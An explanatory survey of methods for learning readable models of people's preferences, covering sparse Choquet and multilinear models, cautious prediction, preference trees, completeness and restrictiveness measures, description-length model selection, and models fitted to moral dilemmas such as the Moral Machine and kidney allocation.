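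Suppose the margin is 0.1 for the person who prefers a job scoring (0.5, 0.5) to jobs scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the Choquet model, the balanced job scores 0.5 whatever the masses are, and each extreme job scores the mass of its one good attribute. Without an interaction, the lowest possible total error is 0.2, for example with masses of 0.5 and 0.5. Moving mass from the single attributes to the pair reduces the error by the amount moved, until it reaches zero at masses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The penalty for that interaction is 0.2λ, so the algorithm keeps it if λ is below 1 and drops it if λ is above 1. If the person makes both choices three times, the errors triple and the threshold for λ rises to 3.

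Penalising the square of each mass instead would shrink the masses as λ grows, but never to zero. In the same example, with each choice made once, the pair's mass would be 0.1 for λ = 5 and 0.01 for λ = 50. The model would therefore include every possible interaction, which a reader would have to work through.

### Getting past a dozen attributes

This minimisation is a linear program, a standard kind of problem for which good software exists. Its size makes it hard to solve, because it needs variables for every possible interaction. There are 4,083 possible interactions among 12 attributes and 131,054 among 17. In Herin and colleagues' tests, the direct method produced no solution beyond 17 attributes.

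Their alternative, iteratively reweighted least squares, solves a series of easier problems with squared penalties. In each round, the algorithm divides the square of each mass by that mass's size in the previous round. It multiplies the square by 5 for a mass that was 0.2 and by 100 for one that was 0.01, so small masses shrink faster and faster. Once the masses stop changing, dividing a mass's square by its size gives its absolute value, which is the original L1 penalty.

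Squared penalties help because they allow a second formulation, the dual, in which the solver looks for one weight per comparison instead of one mass per group. These weights determine the masses. With 500 comparisons, the dual has 501 variables, however many attributes there are.

Setting up the dual still requires sums over all the groups. In the first round every interaction has the same penalty, and a shortcut is available. For the multilinear model, the sum needed for two options with scores x and y is

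(1 + x₁y₁)(1 + x₂y₂) … (1 + xₙyₙ) − 1

With 22 attributes, this takes 22 factors instead of more than four million terms. The Choquet model has a similar shortcut. After the first round, the algorithm discards negligible masses and continues with the rest. Herin and colleagues report that it handled 22 attributes in under 450 seconds.

The fast version can learn a model in which improving an attribute makes an option worse. Ruling this out for twelve attributes takes 24,576 extra constraints, which would cancel the advantage of the dual. When they need this guarantee, Herin and colleagues return to the linear program and add only the constraints that the current solution violates. This took 61 seconds on average for twelve attributes, compared with about 20 minutes when all the constraints were included from the start. With fifteen attributes, adding only the violated constraints took nearly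 an hour.

### What the simulated tests establish

To test accuracy, Herin and colleagues generated random models with few nonzero masses, drew random options, and added a little noise to the scores. They trained on 500 comparisons and tested on 1,000 new ones. They also fitted models limited in advance to pairs, or to pairs and triples. The table gives the average share of new comparisons that each model got wrong.

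| Attributes | Any group, with penalty | Pairs only | Pairs and triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| 12 | 4% | 17% | 23% |
| 16 | 6% | 22% | 49% |

With 16 attributes, the model with triples did no better than chance. It can represent everything the model with pairs can, so its extra error must come from the fitting. It had to estimate 696 masses from 500 comparisons, but the model that allows any group had 65,535 to estimate and did far better.

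However, the simulated people suited the method. Their preferences consisted of a few interactions of the kind that the algorithm looks for, and the algorithm was given their single-attribute scores. Only about 1% of the possible groups among 16 attributes have three members or fewer, so if the random draw was equally likely to pick any group, almost every planted interaction was too large for the limited models to represent. The experiments that Grabisch and Labreuche cite, in which pairs did almost as well as a full capacity, suggest that models limited to small groups may fit real preferences better than they fit these simulated ones.

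A model can also predict well with the wrong interactions. Suppose the true model has a bonus for doing well on all 16 attributes and the fitted model puts it on 15 of them. If scores are random and independent, the smallest of the 15 is also the smallest of the 16 in 15 cases out of 16, so the two models will rarely disagree. Herin and colleagues don't count how many planted interactions their algorithm recovered, but they give one demonstration of recovery using the Hurwicz criterion, which averages an option's best and worst scores. They allowed terms for both the smallest and the largest score in each group of attributes. As the penalty rose, terms disappeared until only the two correct ones remained.

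Other recent methods still limit group size in advance. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) uses Choquet models with pairs only. *On learning capacities of Sugeno integrals with systems of fuzzy relational equations* (2024) studies the Sugeno integral, a relative of the Choquet integral built from maxima and minima, and in practice learns values only for groups up to a chosen size.

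An older alternative includes interactions but doesn't make them readable. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A hybrid machine learning framework for analyzing human decision making*, combine an additive model, which has a readable curve for each attribute, with a neural network that takes in all the attributes at once. A coefficient between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two. But, as with the overlapping job tables, part of the effect of pay could move from its curve into the network without changing any prediction, so the curve may not show the full effect.

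### Declining to predict

Learning with a penalty produces one model even when several are equally good given the answers. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) proposes making a prediction only where the simplest models agree. The options are sets of yes/no attributes, such as the flavours in a frozen yoghurt. A model lists some groups of flavours and gives each a number, and a yoghurt's utility is the sum of the numbers for every listed group it contains.

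In one example, four flavours are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and having the first three together subtracts 10. The first three alone then score −4, and all four score 0, the same as no flavours at all. This model has five numbers, whereas a model with a number for every group of up to three flavours would have 14.

Now suppose the analyst knows only that the person likes the fourth flavour best, then the third, the second and the first. Values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 for the first to fourth flavours fit these answers, and so do 1, 3, 4 and 5. The first and fourth flavours together are worth more than the second and third under the first set (6 against 5), but less under the other (6 against 7). Most algorithms would pick one set and predict accordingly, but the cautious method makes no prediction. It calculates the smallest advantage that one option could have over the other, given the answers so far,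 and predicts a preference only if that advantage is positive.

The list of groups can be uncertain too. Someone who picks strawberry over mango may like strawberry or dislike mango, and either explanation needs only one number. The two explanations lead to different predictions about whether a yoghurt with both flavours is better than a plain one.

Gilbert and colleagues call a model simpler if its largest group is smaller, and break ties by the number of groups. The revised and extended version, *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023), proves that finding the smallest possible group size is fast but finding the fewest groups is NP-hard. Herin and colleagues' penalty avoids that difficulty by adding up the sizes of the masses instead of counting them.

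The 2022 tests used five attributes and simulated users who sorted up to 25 options into tiers. After about 15 options, the cautious method was more accurate than the two methods that predicted more freely. The 2023 tests used eight attributes and between 12 and 29 rated options. When the method predicted a preference and the simulated user had one, the prediction was right more than 85% of the time in almost every test. As in Herin and colleagues' tests, the simulated users' preferences came from the family of models that the method fits. The answers also contained no mistakes, which matters more because the cautious method has no allowance for errors and would have to explain a mistaken answer by adding an interaction.

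Gilbert and colleagues also tested the method on film ratings from 50 real people, describing each film by eight genres. The method made a prediction for 60% of pairs, and 76% of those predictions were correct. Linear regression with interaction terms made a prediction for every pair, and 55% were correct.

The cautious method's apparently large gain came mostly from making fewer predictions about ties, because the measure counts any prediction about two equally rated films as wrong. Regression was right on 90% of the pairs with different ratings, so roughly 39 of every 100 pairs must have been ties, which account for most of its errors. The cautious method correctly predicted 83% of the pairs with different ratings. Making fewer predictions about ties is useful, but it doesn't show that the method modelled people's tastes better.

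### Trees

A decision tree represents interactions without listing groups. It sorts options using a series of yes/no questions and gives the same score to all options with the same answers. For example, a tree might first separate office jobs from jobs done at home, and then split only the office jobs by whether the commute exceeds half an hour. The commute then affects the scores of office jobs only.

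*DT-PBO* (Leenders, Quadt and colleagues, 2025) builds such trees directly from comparisons. It scores each possible split by counting the comparisons with the winner above the threshold and the loser below it, subtracting those with the reverse, taking the absolute value and dividing by the total number of comparisons. Suppose a person prefers a job with 4 days of travel a month to one with 2 days and to one with 8, and prefers 2 days to 8. A split at 3 days scores 0, because the comparisons of 4 with 2 and 2 with 8 cancel out, and 4 and 8 are on the same side. A split at 6 days scores 2/3, so the algorithm chooses it. This leaves 4 and 2 days on the same side, and a second split at 3 days separates them. The resulting tree ranks jobs with 3 to 6 days of travel highest.

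Lower splits use only the comparisons that earlier splits left unsettled, so the data run out quickly and the tree stays small. However, choosing one split at a time can miss a pure interaction. If a person only wants their jacket and trousers to match, they will choose black trousers with a black jacket but not with a white one. With evenly spread comparisons, a split on either garment alone scores 0. The algorithm will then split first on an irrelevant attribute that happens to score slightly higher, even though splitting on both garments would predict every choice.

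Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, had earlier used trees in reinforcement learning, where a software agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The tree divides the situations an agent can be in into regions, each with its own reward per time step. People compare recordings of the agent's behaviour, and the algorithm uses their comparisons to give each recording an overall score. It spreads that score evenly over the recording's time steps, grows a tree to fit the result, and then prunes the tree to balance accuracy against the number of regions.

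Bewley and Lecue tested this on four tasks, using 600 to 620 comparisons for each, which would take a person about an hour. When a program answered the comparisons using each task's standard reward, agents trained on the learned trees did as well as ordinary agents or slightly worse. Answers from 62 people gave good results for balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, but not for driving a car to a goal or crossing a maze.

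The error was visible in the car's tree, which rewarded getting close to the goal but also penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point. The car always started facing right, and in most of the successful recordings it had driven straight forwards. The algorithm could not detect that driving straight was incidental. A neural network could have learned the same penalty, but the error would have been much harder to find.

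In another test, one person gave feedback while the agent was still learning. When Bewley and Lecue stopped updating the reward after 100 attempts at the landing task, it favoured being near the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. Spreading the same number of comparisons over more of the training produced a tree that penalised fast descents, and the landings became softer.

### Choosing the next question

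Asking better questions can reduce the number a person has to answer. One approach measures regret, which is the most the person could lose by accepting the current recommendation, under any model that fits their answers so far. In the yoghurt example with two possible sets of values, either recommendation could lose 1, and asking the person to compare the two yoghurts directly would settle which to recommend. Braziunas and Boutilier use regret for GAI models, and *RIGA* (2023) describes an interactive regret-based method that covers Choquet models.

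Leenders and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps a utility estimate and a degree of uncertainty for every region of the tree. It chooses the comparison in which the preferred option has the highest expected utility. Suppose region A is worth 1.0, region C is worth 0.95, and region B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1.8. Comparing A with C gives a utility of 1.0. Comparing A with B gives 1.8 half the time and 1.0 otherwise, an average of 1.4, so the algorithm asks about B even though its average is the lowest of the three. The algorithm always rates two options in the same region equally, so it needs a separate rule for refining the region that currently looks best.

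The main alternative to the tree here is the Gaussian process, which is hard to interpret. Leenders and colleagues compared them using eight standard mathematical functions as artificial decision-makers, with 20 starting comparisons and 200 further questions. The tree did better on three functions, about as well on three and worse on two, both smooth functions that a tree has to approximate with steps. It also did poorly on smooth functions of more than about seven attributes, but it ran 10 to 400 times faster.

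On real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the tree predicted 88.8% of new comparisons correctly and the Gaussian process 89.5%, so using the tree, which people can read, reduced accuracy very little. Both found the person's favourite in fewer than nine questions about 70% of the time. This was a small saving, because comparing each sushi in turn with the best so far always finds the favourite in nine questions. Unlike that procedure, the tree can also predict preferences about sushi that the person hasn't ranked.

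### Decision-makers from outside the family

Testing a model on preferences it can represent exactly shows little about how well it fits others. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, published in October 2026, therefore tests trees on artificial decision-makers whose utilities aren't trees. Some judge a design by its worst weighted shortfall from the ideal. Others follow a formula based on psychological research, in which falling below a reference level can matter a great deal. A search program generates designs with two to five competing objectives, pausing four times to ask a total of 8 to 20 questions. It uses the fitted tree to focus on designs the decision-maker seems to prefer.

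With five objectives, the best design in the tree's final set was significantly better than the Gaussian process's in 52 of 80 cases and worse in 10. But the average design in the tree's set was worse in 55 cases and better in 9. The tree narrowed the search less, so its final set was more varied and more likely to include an excellent design among mediocre ones.

The tree's advantage over the Gaussian process at including an excellent design doesn't show that it learned the preferences more accurately, because an ordinary search that asked no questions did even better by not narrowing the search at all. The average design is a better sign of how much the questions helped. Compared with the ordinary search, the tree improved the average design by 34% and the Gaussian process by 53%.

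The study also included an older kind of tree, which learns from the differences between two options instead of the options themselves. It has to treat a drop from 10 to 9 like a drop from 5 to 4. For every type of decision-maker, it ranked last at finding the best design. It did worst for those with a high reference level, for whom the same drop can be harmless from one starting value and serious from another.

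In a final demonstration, an artificial decision-maker that preferred less weight, less deceleration in a crash and less intrusion into the cabin answered 12 questions about car designs. According to the tree, the best designs had intrusion below 0.07 metres, deceleration below 8.33 on the study's scale, and weight of at least 1,676 kilograms. The weight condition arose because, among the available designs, a heavier car allowed lower deceleration or less intrusion. The tree correctly identified the region with the preferred designs, but anyone reading its splits as a list of values would wrongly conclude that the decision-maker preferred heavier cars.

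## Measuring how much a model explains and how much it rules out

Accuracy alone is hard to interpret when the choices come from real people. A model may score poorly because it misses something or because people's answers are partly unpredictable, and economists use a measure called completeness to interpret such scores. They use a second measure, restrictiveness, to interpret good scores, since a model may score well because it is right or because it could have fitted almost any answers.

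### Completeness

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) measures where a model's error falls between the error of a naive baseline rule and the lowest error that any rule using the same information could achieve.

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

Suppose two people each give their certainty equivalents for two lotteries, meaning the sure amounts they consider as good as each lottery. They name $7 and $9 for an even chance of $20 or nothing, and $3 and $5 for a 10% chance of $20. A naive rule predicts the average payouts, $10 and $2, and has a mean squared error of 5. The best predictions that ignore who is answering are the average answers, $8 and $4, with an error of 1. A model that predicts $8 and $3 has an error of 1.5, so its completeness is (5 − 1.5)/(5 − 1) = 0.875.

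Raw accuracy can be misleading without this correction. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues tested a model of how people play unfamiliar games. The model predicted the wrong action 49% of the time in one set of games and 44% in another. The lowest achievable errors were 41% and 34%, so the model was about equally complete in both (68% and 67%).

A lookup table, which predicts the average answer that other people gave to the same question, provides an estimate of the best achievable error. This requires many answers to every question.

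### Prospect theory and the Zurich lotteries

Their main example is cumulative prospect theory, an influential model of choice under risk by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. For a lottery that pays a larger prize with probability p and a smaller one otherwise, a common version with three parameters is

u(certainty equivalent) = w(p) × u(larger prize) + (1 − w(p)) × u(smaller prize)

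u(z) = z^α

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If α is below 1, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The function w turns the probability into a decision weight. A γ below 1 makes the weights less sensitive to changes in mid-range probabilities, and δ raises or lowers the weight on the larger prize. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.25 and a 90% chance gets 0.75. If α is 1, the person values these chances of winning $20 at $5 and $15. Lowering δ to 0.5 reduces the weights to about 0.14 and 0.6. When all three parameters equal 1, the predicted value of a gamble is its average payout.

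The data come from an experiment by Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, in which 179 students in Zurich gave certainty equivalents for 50 two-outcome lotteries, half involving gains and half losses. The average-payout rule had an error of 103.81 and the lookup table 65.58. Prospect theory, with a separate curvature for losses, had an error of 67.38, which makes it 95% complete. Expected utility, which curves the value of money but keeps the true probabilities, was 11% complete.

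Prospect theory therefore captured nearly everything about the average answer that could be predicted from the prizes and probabilities. It may not have predicted each student well, because the lookup table's large remaining error includes the differences between students.

### Restrictiveness and the frontier

In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) measure how much of such a fit comes from flexibility by fitting the model to randomly generated certainty equivalents that obey a few basic rules. For example, each must lie between the two prizes, and none may fall when a prize or the chance of the larger prize rises.

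restrictiveness = model's average error on made-up behaviour / baseline's average error on it

If a model has errors of 1, 2 and 3 on three made-up people and the baseline has errors of 5, 10 and 5, restrictiveness is 6/20 = 0.3. A value of 0 means that the model can fit everything the basic rules allow, and 1 means that it does no better than the baseline. (The 2020 version averages the ratios for each made-up person, but later papers divide the averages as here.)

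The three-parameter version of prospect theory removed 95% of the baseline error on the students' answers to the gain lotteries. It also removed 71% of the baseline error on random behaviour (a restrictiveness of 0.29), so much of its success came from its flexibility.

A good model scores high on both scales. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one, and the models that no other dominates form a frontier. Moving along the frontier trades completeness for restrictiveness or the reverse, and the two scales don't determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

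### The same lotteries with language models

Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, extend restrictiveness to any procedure that takes in data and returns predictions, including tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on synthetic tables so they can make predictions from a new table straight away. They also have a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, write prediction programs, either in a single reply without running code or as an agent that runs code for up to 20 rounds before answering.

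They measured restrictiveness on 100 made-up behaviours, using 100 lotteries for fitting and 1,000 for scoring. They measured completeness on the Zurich students' 4,459 answers about gains, using the tabular foundation model TabPFN as the benchmark for the best achievable performance.

| Model or procedure | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory: α, γ and δ | 0.976 | 0.123 |
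| Prospect theory: γ and δ | 0.951 | 0.148 |
| Prospect theory: α and γ | 0.976 | 0.584 |
| Prospect theory: γ only | 0.685 | 0.737 |
| Expected utility: α only | 0.249 | 0.852 |
| Gaussian process | 1.002 | 0.017 |
| TabPFN | 1 | 0.014 |
| Language model, single reply | 0.988 | 0.328 |
| Language model, agent | 0.989 | 0.025 |

The version with only α and γ nearly matches the language models and TabPFN on the students' answers and rules out far more than they do. It also dominates the full version, because fixing δ at 1 leaves completeness the same to three decimal places and raises restrictiveness from 0.123 to 0.584.

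With δ fixed at 1, an even chance always gets a weight of 0.5. The study also keeps α at or below 1, so the model can never assign an even chance of $20 or nothing a value above $10. With δ = 3 and α = 1, the value would be $15. Letting δ vary wasn't necessary to fit the students' average answers, but it might be for a model of one keen gambler.

The choice of α and γ isn't a settled finding about how people value risk. In Fudenberg, Gao and Liang's 2020 figures, the version with γ and δ scored higher than the version with α and γ on both completeness (0.91 against 0.84) and restrictiveness (0.49 against 0.43). In the 2026 figures, the version with α and γ scores higher on both. The 2020 analysis used a formula that did not convert utility back into money, which gave α a different role, and it drew its made-up behaviours from a different distribution.

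Neither scale measures whether a person can read the model. The agent and TabPFN score similarly, but TabPFN returns predictions without a readable formula. In all ten fits to the students' answers, the agent returned a short formula with a utility function and a weighting function, as in prospect theory. On made-up behaviour, it used formulas of this kind only 10% of the time and otherwise chose more flexible methods. So a procedure that could fit almost anything can still return a readable model when the data suit one.

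High restrictiveness can also be a sign that a procedure produces poor models. When the language model answered in a single reply, 28 of its 100 programs for the made-up data used fixed numbers instead of estimating them. Those programs had a restrictiveness of 0.659, compared with 0.206 for the rest. Telling the model that it was a data scientist and should train a machine-learning method reduced overall restrictiveness from 0.328 to 0.138 and left completeness at 0.988. The language models' completeness may also be inflated, because the Zurich data are public and could have been in their training data.

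### Better predictions without better trade-offs

Fudenberg, Gao and You also compared three standard models for predicting each breakfast cereal's market share from its price, its sugar content and whether it goes mushy in milk. Multinomial logit (four parameters) extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. It assumes that when one cereal's price rises, the customers it loses spread over the alternatives in proportion to their market shares, even if one alternative is a much closer substitute. Nested logit (six parameters) relaxes this assumption by grouping similar products, and mixed logit (fourteen parameters) does so by letting the weights vary between consumers.

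The researchers generated 200 made-up demand systems and fitted every model to market shares alone. They checked how well the fitted models reproduced price elasticities, the percentage changes in shares when a price rises by 1%. An own-price elasticity measures the change for the product whose price rose, and a cross-price elasticity measures the change for another product. The table gives errors relative to a baseline, after fitting to 100 markets.

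| Model or procedure | Market shares | Own-price elasticities | Cross-price elasticities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.267 |
| Nested logit | 0.173 | 0.409 | 0.392 |
| Mixed logit | 0.140 | 0.310 | 0.416 |
| TabPFN | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.172 |
| Language model, agent | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.106 |

Mixed logit fitted the shares best of the three standard models, but its error on cross-price elasticities was more than 50% higher than multinomial logit's. Richer formulas may still be able to represent the right elasticities. The models were fitted only to match shares, and the parameters that did this best gave less accurate estimates of substitution between products. More flexibility did not always increase error, since TabPFN and the agent had lower errors on all three measures.

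Elasticities matter for reading values from choices because they reflect how buyers trade price against everything else. On real cereal data, the three logit models had almost the same completeness (0.165, 0.162 and 0.167). Such data also don't directly reveal the true elasticities, so an analyst with only real choices could not see the errors that the simulation exposed.

### Which made-up behaviours to allow

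Restrictiveness is defined only relative to a set of made-up behaviours. When Fudenberg, Gao and Liang slightly changed the distribution that generated them, the restrictiveness of prospect theory ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. On lotteries with three outcomes, its restrictiveness was 0.50. Rankings seem steadier than the numbers. When Fudenberg, Gao and You generated behaviours in a quite different way, restrictiveness fell from 0.584 to 0.498 for the version with α and γ and barely changed for the full version, but the order of the fourteen procedures they compared stayed almost the same.

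*Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (2026) shows that if analysts measure misfit by correlation and allow ever finer made-up behaviours, every model that data could refute becomes fully restrictive, so the scale no longer distinguishes between them. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, restrictiveness limits how far a model's error on a sample can differ from its error on new data. This connects restrictiveness to older measures from learning theory, such as the VC dimension.

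What a model rules out also depends on which parameter values are considered plausible. Economists who use prospect theory usually expect γ to be well below 1, for example. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) accounts for such expectations by drawing parameter values from the range that earlier studies found, instead of fitting them to the Zurich data. With those values, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that disappoint them, kept only 3%. The formulas alone excluded little, but restricting the parameters to plausible values excluded most of what the formulas allowed. Under this restriction, prospect theory was the only one of the three theories on the frontier.

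This suggests that an analyst who has only a few choices from one person could keep a flexible formula and favour parameter values that are common among other people. This would work badly for someone unusual.

### Scoring theories as data compression

A frontier leaves the final choice of model open. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, obtains a single ranking by looking for the model that gives the shortest description of the data. The method follows an older statistical principle called minimum description length:

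description length = −log(probability of the data under the best-fitting parameters) + complexity

To calculate a model's complexity, one fits the model separately to every dataset that could have occurred, adds up the probabilities that each fitted version gives to its own dataset, and takes the logarithm of the total.

For example, three yes/no answers have eight possible patterns, and listing the answers takes three bits. A model that can fit all eight patterns perfectly has a total of 8 and a complexity of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so it saves nothing. A second model has two possible settings, each of which gives a probability of 0.79 to a different pattern and 0.03 to each of the other seven. Its total is 2 × 0.79 + 6 × 0.03 = 1.76, and its complexity is about 0.8 bits. The description takes about 1.2 bits if the person's answers match one of the two favoured patterns, and about 5.9 bits otherwise,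 which is worse than listing the answers.

Complexity measured this way can differ between models with the same number of parameters. Cueva simulated answers from two models with two parameters each, one that only curves the value of money and one that only weights probabilities. The probability model can fit a much wider range of answers. When the curvature model had generated the data, two standard criteria that penalise the number of parameters identified it only 48% of the time. Cross-validation, which compares models by their accuracy on held-out answers, identified it 68% of the time, and compression did so 99% of the time. When the probability model had generated the data, all the methods identified it about 99% of the time.

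A model's complexity also depends on the questions asked. In another simulation, Cueva compared one-parameter versions of these models. When all the prizes were similar, curvature made little difference to the predictions, and the curvature model's complexity fell from 2.50 to 0.19 (in natural logarithms). Cross-validation then recognised the curvature model only 56% of the time. Held-out accuracy can therefore favour the wrong model when the questions hardly test what the right model describes.

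Cueva also reanalysed the Zurich data one student at a time, with 50 answers each. Compression assigned 86 of the 179 students to a model with only γ, 56 to a model with γ and δ, and 15 to the full model with separate curvatures for gains and losses. Cross-validation assigned 26, 43 and 78 students to the same three models. The choice of method matters for models of individuals, because under compression much of the extra detail selected by cross-validation does not improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

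The simulations are better evidence for compression than the reanalysis, but the true model was always one of the candidates in the simulations. The method requires a minimum level of noise, without which complexity would be infinite. Cueva bases this minimum on the experiment's answer scale, which divided the range between the prizes into 20 steps. The method also selects the shortest description, which isn't necessarily the easiest to read.

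### Thousands of gambles, but few attributes

Prospect theory's near-perfect completeness was measured on a small set of lotteries. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) lists other laboratory settings, including lotteries with three outcomes, where economic models performed nearly as well as the best flexible methods. Liang adds that machine learning might still outperform them with more data.

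Researchers had already seen this happen with gambles. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced a dataset of more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems, and argued that ordinary neural networks had predicted poorly mainly because they had too little data. The paper improved the networks' predictions on small datasets by first training them on synthetic choices generated by psychological theories. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues then studied more than 10,000 pairs of gambles in a 2021 *Science* paper. According to *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), they searched for the best form of each classic theory, but an unconstrained neural network trained on the whole dataset predicted better than all existing psychological theories.

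Later work has tried to turn such predictive success into explanations. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained language models on gambles from the same line of research and collected the psychological mechanisms mentioned in their written reasoning, including overweighting of large gains, uncertainty aversion and near-miss effects. These explanations are easy to read, but the mechanisms they mention may not be what produced the predictions.

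The two scales work well for the Zurich lotteries, which have only three attributes (two prizes and a probability). Ten attributes with five levels each would give 9,765,625 possible options, far too many for a lookup table. The analyst would have to estimate the best achievable error with another flexible model, which might not reach it. In the cereal study, the language-model agent had a completeness of 1.149, so it beat the benchmark that was meant to represent the best achievable prediction.

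Lotteries also have a natural baseline, the average payout, and few people would dispute the rule that made-up behaviour should favour more money over less. Choices about which patient should receive a kidney have no average payout to use as a baseline, and people may disagree about which preferences are reasonable enough to include in the made-up behaviour.

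## Models fitted to people's moral choices

The first models fitted to very large sets of moral choices were additive, mainly because such models are easy to fit. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. Each dilemma has two options, such as staying on course and killing three elderly pedestrians or swerving and killing the passengers.

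Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed settling such dilemmas by a vote among fitted models, one for each visitor. They had about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors. Each model calculated an outcome's utility as a weighted sum of 23 attributes, including the number of characters of each of twenty kinds and whether they were crossing legally. With this formula, any search that keeps improving the fit ends at the best weights, so a program could fit 1.3 million models. A single model using the average of everyone's weights picked the same winner as an estimate of the full vote in 98.2% of two-option dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues note that a richer formula would need new methods for both fitting the models and combining them.

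Each visitor's model had 23 weights but was fitted to only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with ten attributes and 20 artificial voters, the fitted models picked the right winner from five options 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% with 100.

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also used a weighted sum "for simplicity", but designed their model to learn from only a few answers per person. They reduced the attributes to 18 shared features, so that a female doctor counts both as female and as a doctor. They also assumed that people in the same group have similar weights, which let them use other people's answers to help estimate one person's weights. They fitted the model to eight answers from each person and predicted the next five. Its accuracy rose as they added more people, up to 128, while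 models fitted to each person separately did not improve. More recently, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also uses an additive model, with 24 weights fitted to each country's Moral Machine answers.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used 15 million answers pooled across visitors to measure how much predictive accuracy the additive form loses. A weighted sum with 22 parameters predicted 75.6% of held-out answers, and a neural network with over 3,000 parameters predicted 76.8%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the weighted sum achieved about 96% of the network's improvement over chance.

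To find what the weighted sum missed, Agrawal and colleagues looked at the dilemmas where it disagreed most with the network. They did not rely on its largest errors on the raw answers, because many of these were noise. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas at most 25.5% chose to kill the humans. Adding readable rules to the weighted sum, some of them interactions, raised its accuracy to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

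One of these interactions concerns children who cross illegally. If the choice is between a girl and an old woman, adding another woman to each side doesn't change the prediction of a weighted sum, because the two added women cancel out. Visitors' choices mostly followed this pattern, but when the girl's side was crossing illegally, visitors penalised it more if it included an adult. In a follow-up experiment, this difference was significant in three of the four versions tested.

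Pooled answers cannot show how many people reason this way. If a rule slightly improves the pooled model, most people might follow it a little, or a few might follow it strictly. To find out which, researchers have to fit models to individuals.

### Shortcuts for comparing patients

Cousins and colleagues do this for choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. They want a model that describes how a person decides as well as predicting the choice, so they start from the shortcuts people report using. Psychologists call these heuristics, meaning strategies that ignore some of the information to make a decision quicker or easier. Cousins and colleagues discuss three in particular:

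- A threshold treats all values on the same side of a cut-off as equal, for example by counting only whether a patient has dependents.
- Tallying counts how many attributes favour each patient and picks the one with more.
- The prominent-feature rule decides on the most important attribute alone, and moves to the next only if the patients are tied.

These rules can disagree. Suppose patient A has three dependents, would gain 10 years of life and has waited 4 years, while patient B has one dependent, would gain 20 years and has waited 7. Tallying favours B by two attributes to one. The prominent-feature rule favours A if dependents come first. But if the person also applies a threshold, considering only whether a patient has any dependents, the two patients tie on that attribute. The person then decides by the next attribute, which favours B whether it is years of life gained or waiting time.

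In Cousins and colleagues' model, a person first edits each attribute, which can mean ignoring it, applying a threshold, giving less weight to each further unit, or leaving the value as it is. The person then combines the edited values by one of several rules, such as following the most prominent value or adding them all up.

The way a person edits one attribute may depend on another attribute, which Cousins and colleagues call the context. For example, someone might consider years of life gained only for patients without dependents. The model can therefore include interactions and remain fairly readable, since a reader can still look at one attribute's curve at a time. However, each attribute needs a separate curve for every level of the context.

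### What each axiom adds

Cousins and colleagues also derive the model from five axioms, which are conditions on the probability of choosing one option over another.

Complementarity requires that the order of presentation make no difference, so the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over A add up to 1. If the options can be listed one by one, it follows that the probability depends only on a difference between two scores. This result excludes almost no pattern of choices. Suppose patients A, B and C have scores of 1, 2 and 4. The differences are 1 for B over A, 2 for C over B, and 3 for C over A. Because the differences are all distinct, we can assign any probability to each, say 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. B is then usually chosen over A, C over B, and A over C.

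Two further axioms rule out such cycles. Weak transitivity requires that the probability of choosing A over C can be calculated from those of A over B and B over C by a continuous formula. Codomain span requires that, for any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another option it would beat with that probability. Together with complementarity, these axioms imply that each option has a single score, and that the probability of choosing one option over another rises with the difference between their scores along an S-shaped curve. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, if A beats B and B beats C with a probability of 0.75 each, the odds are 3 to 1 in both cases. Multiplying these odds gives 9 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 0.9.

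So far the score could depend on the attributes in any way. Noninteractive compositionality requires that we can work out the effect of changing two attributes from the effects of changing each one alone. The score is then a sum of curves, one for each attribute. Conditionally interactive compositionality is weaker because it requires this only for attributes outside the context. It gives a separate additive model for each combination of context levels.

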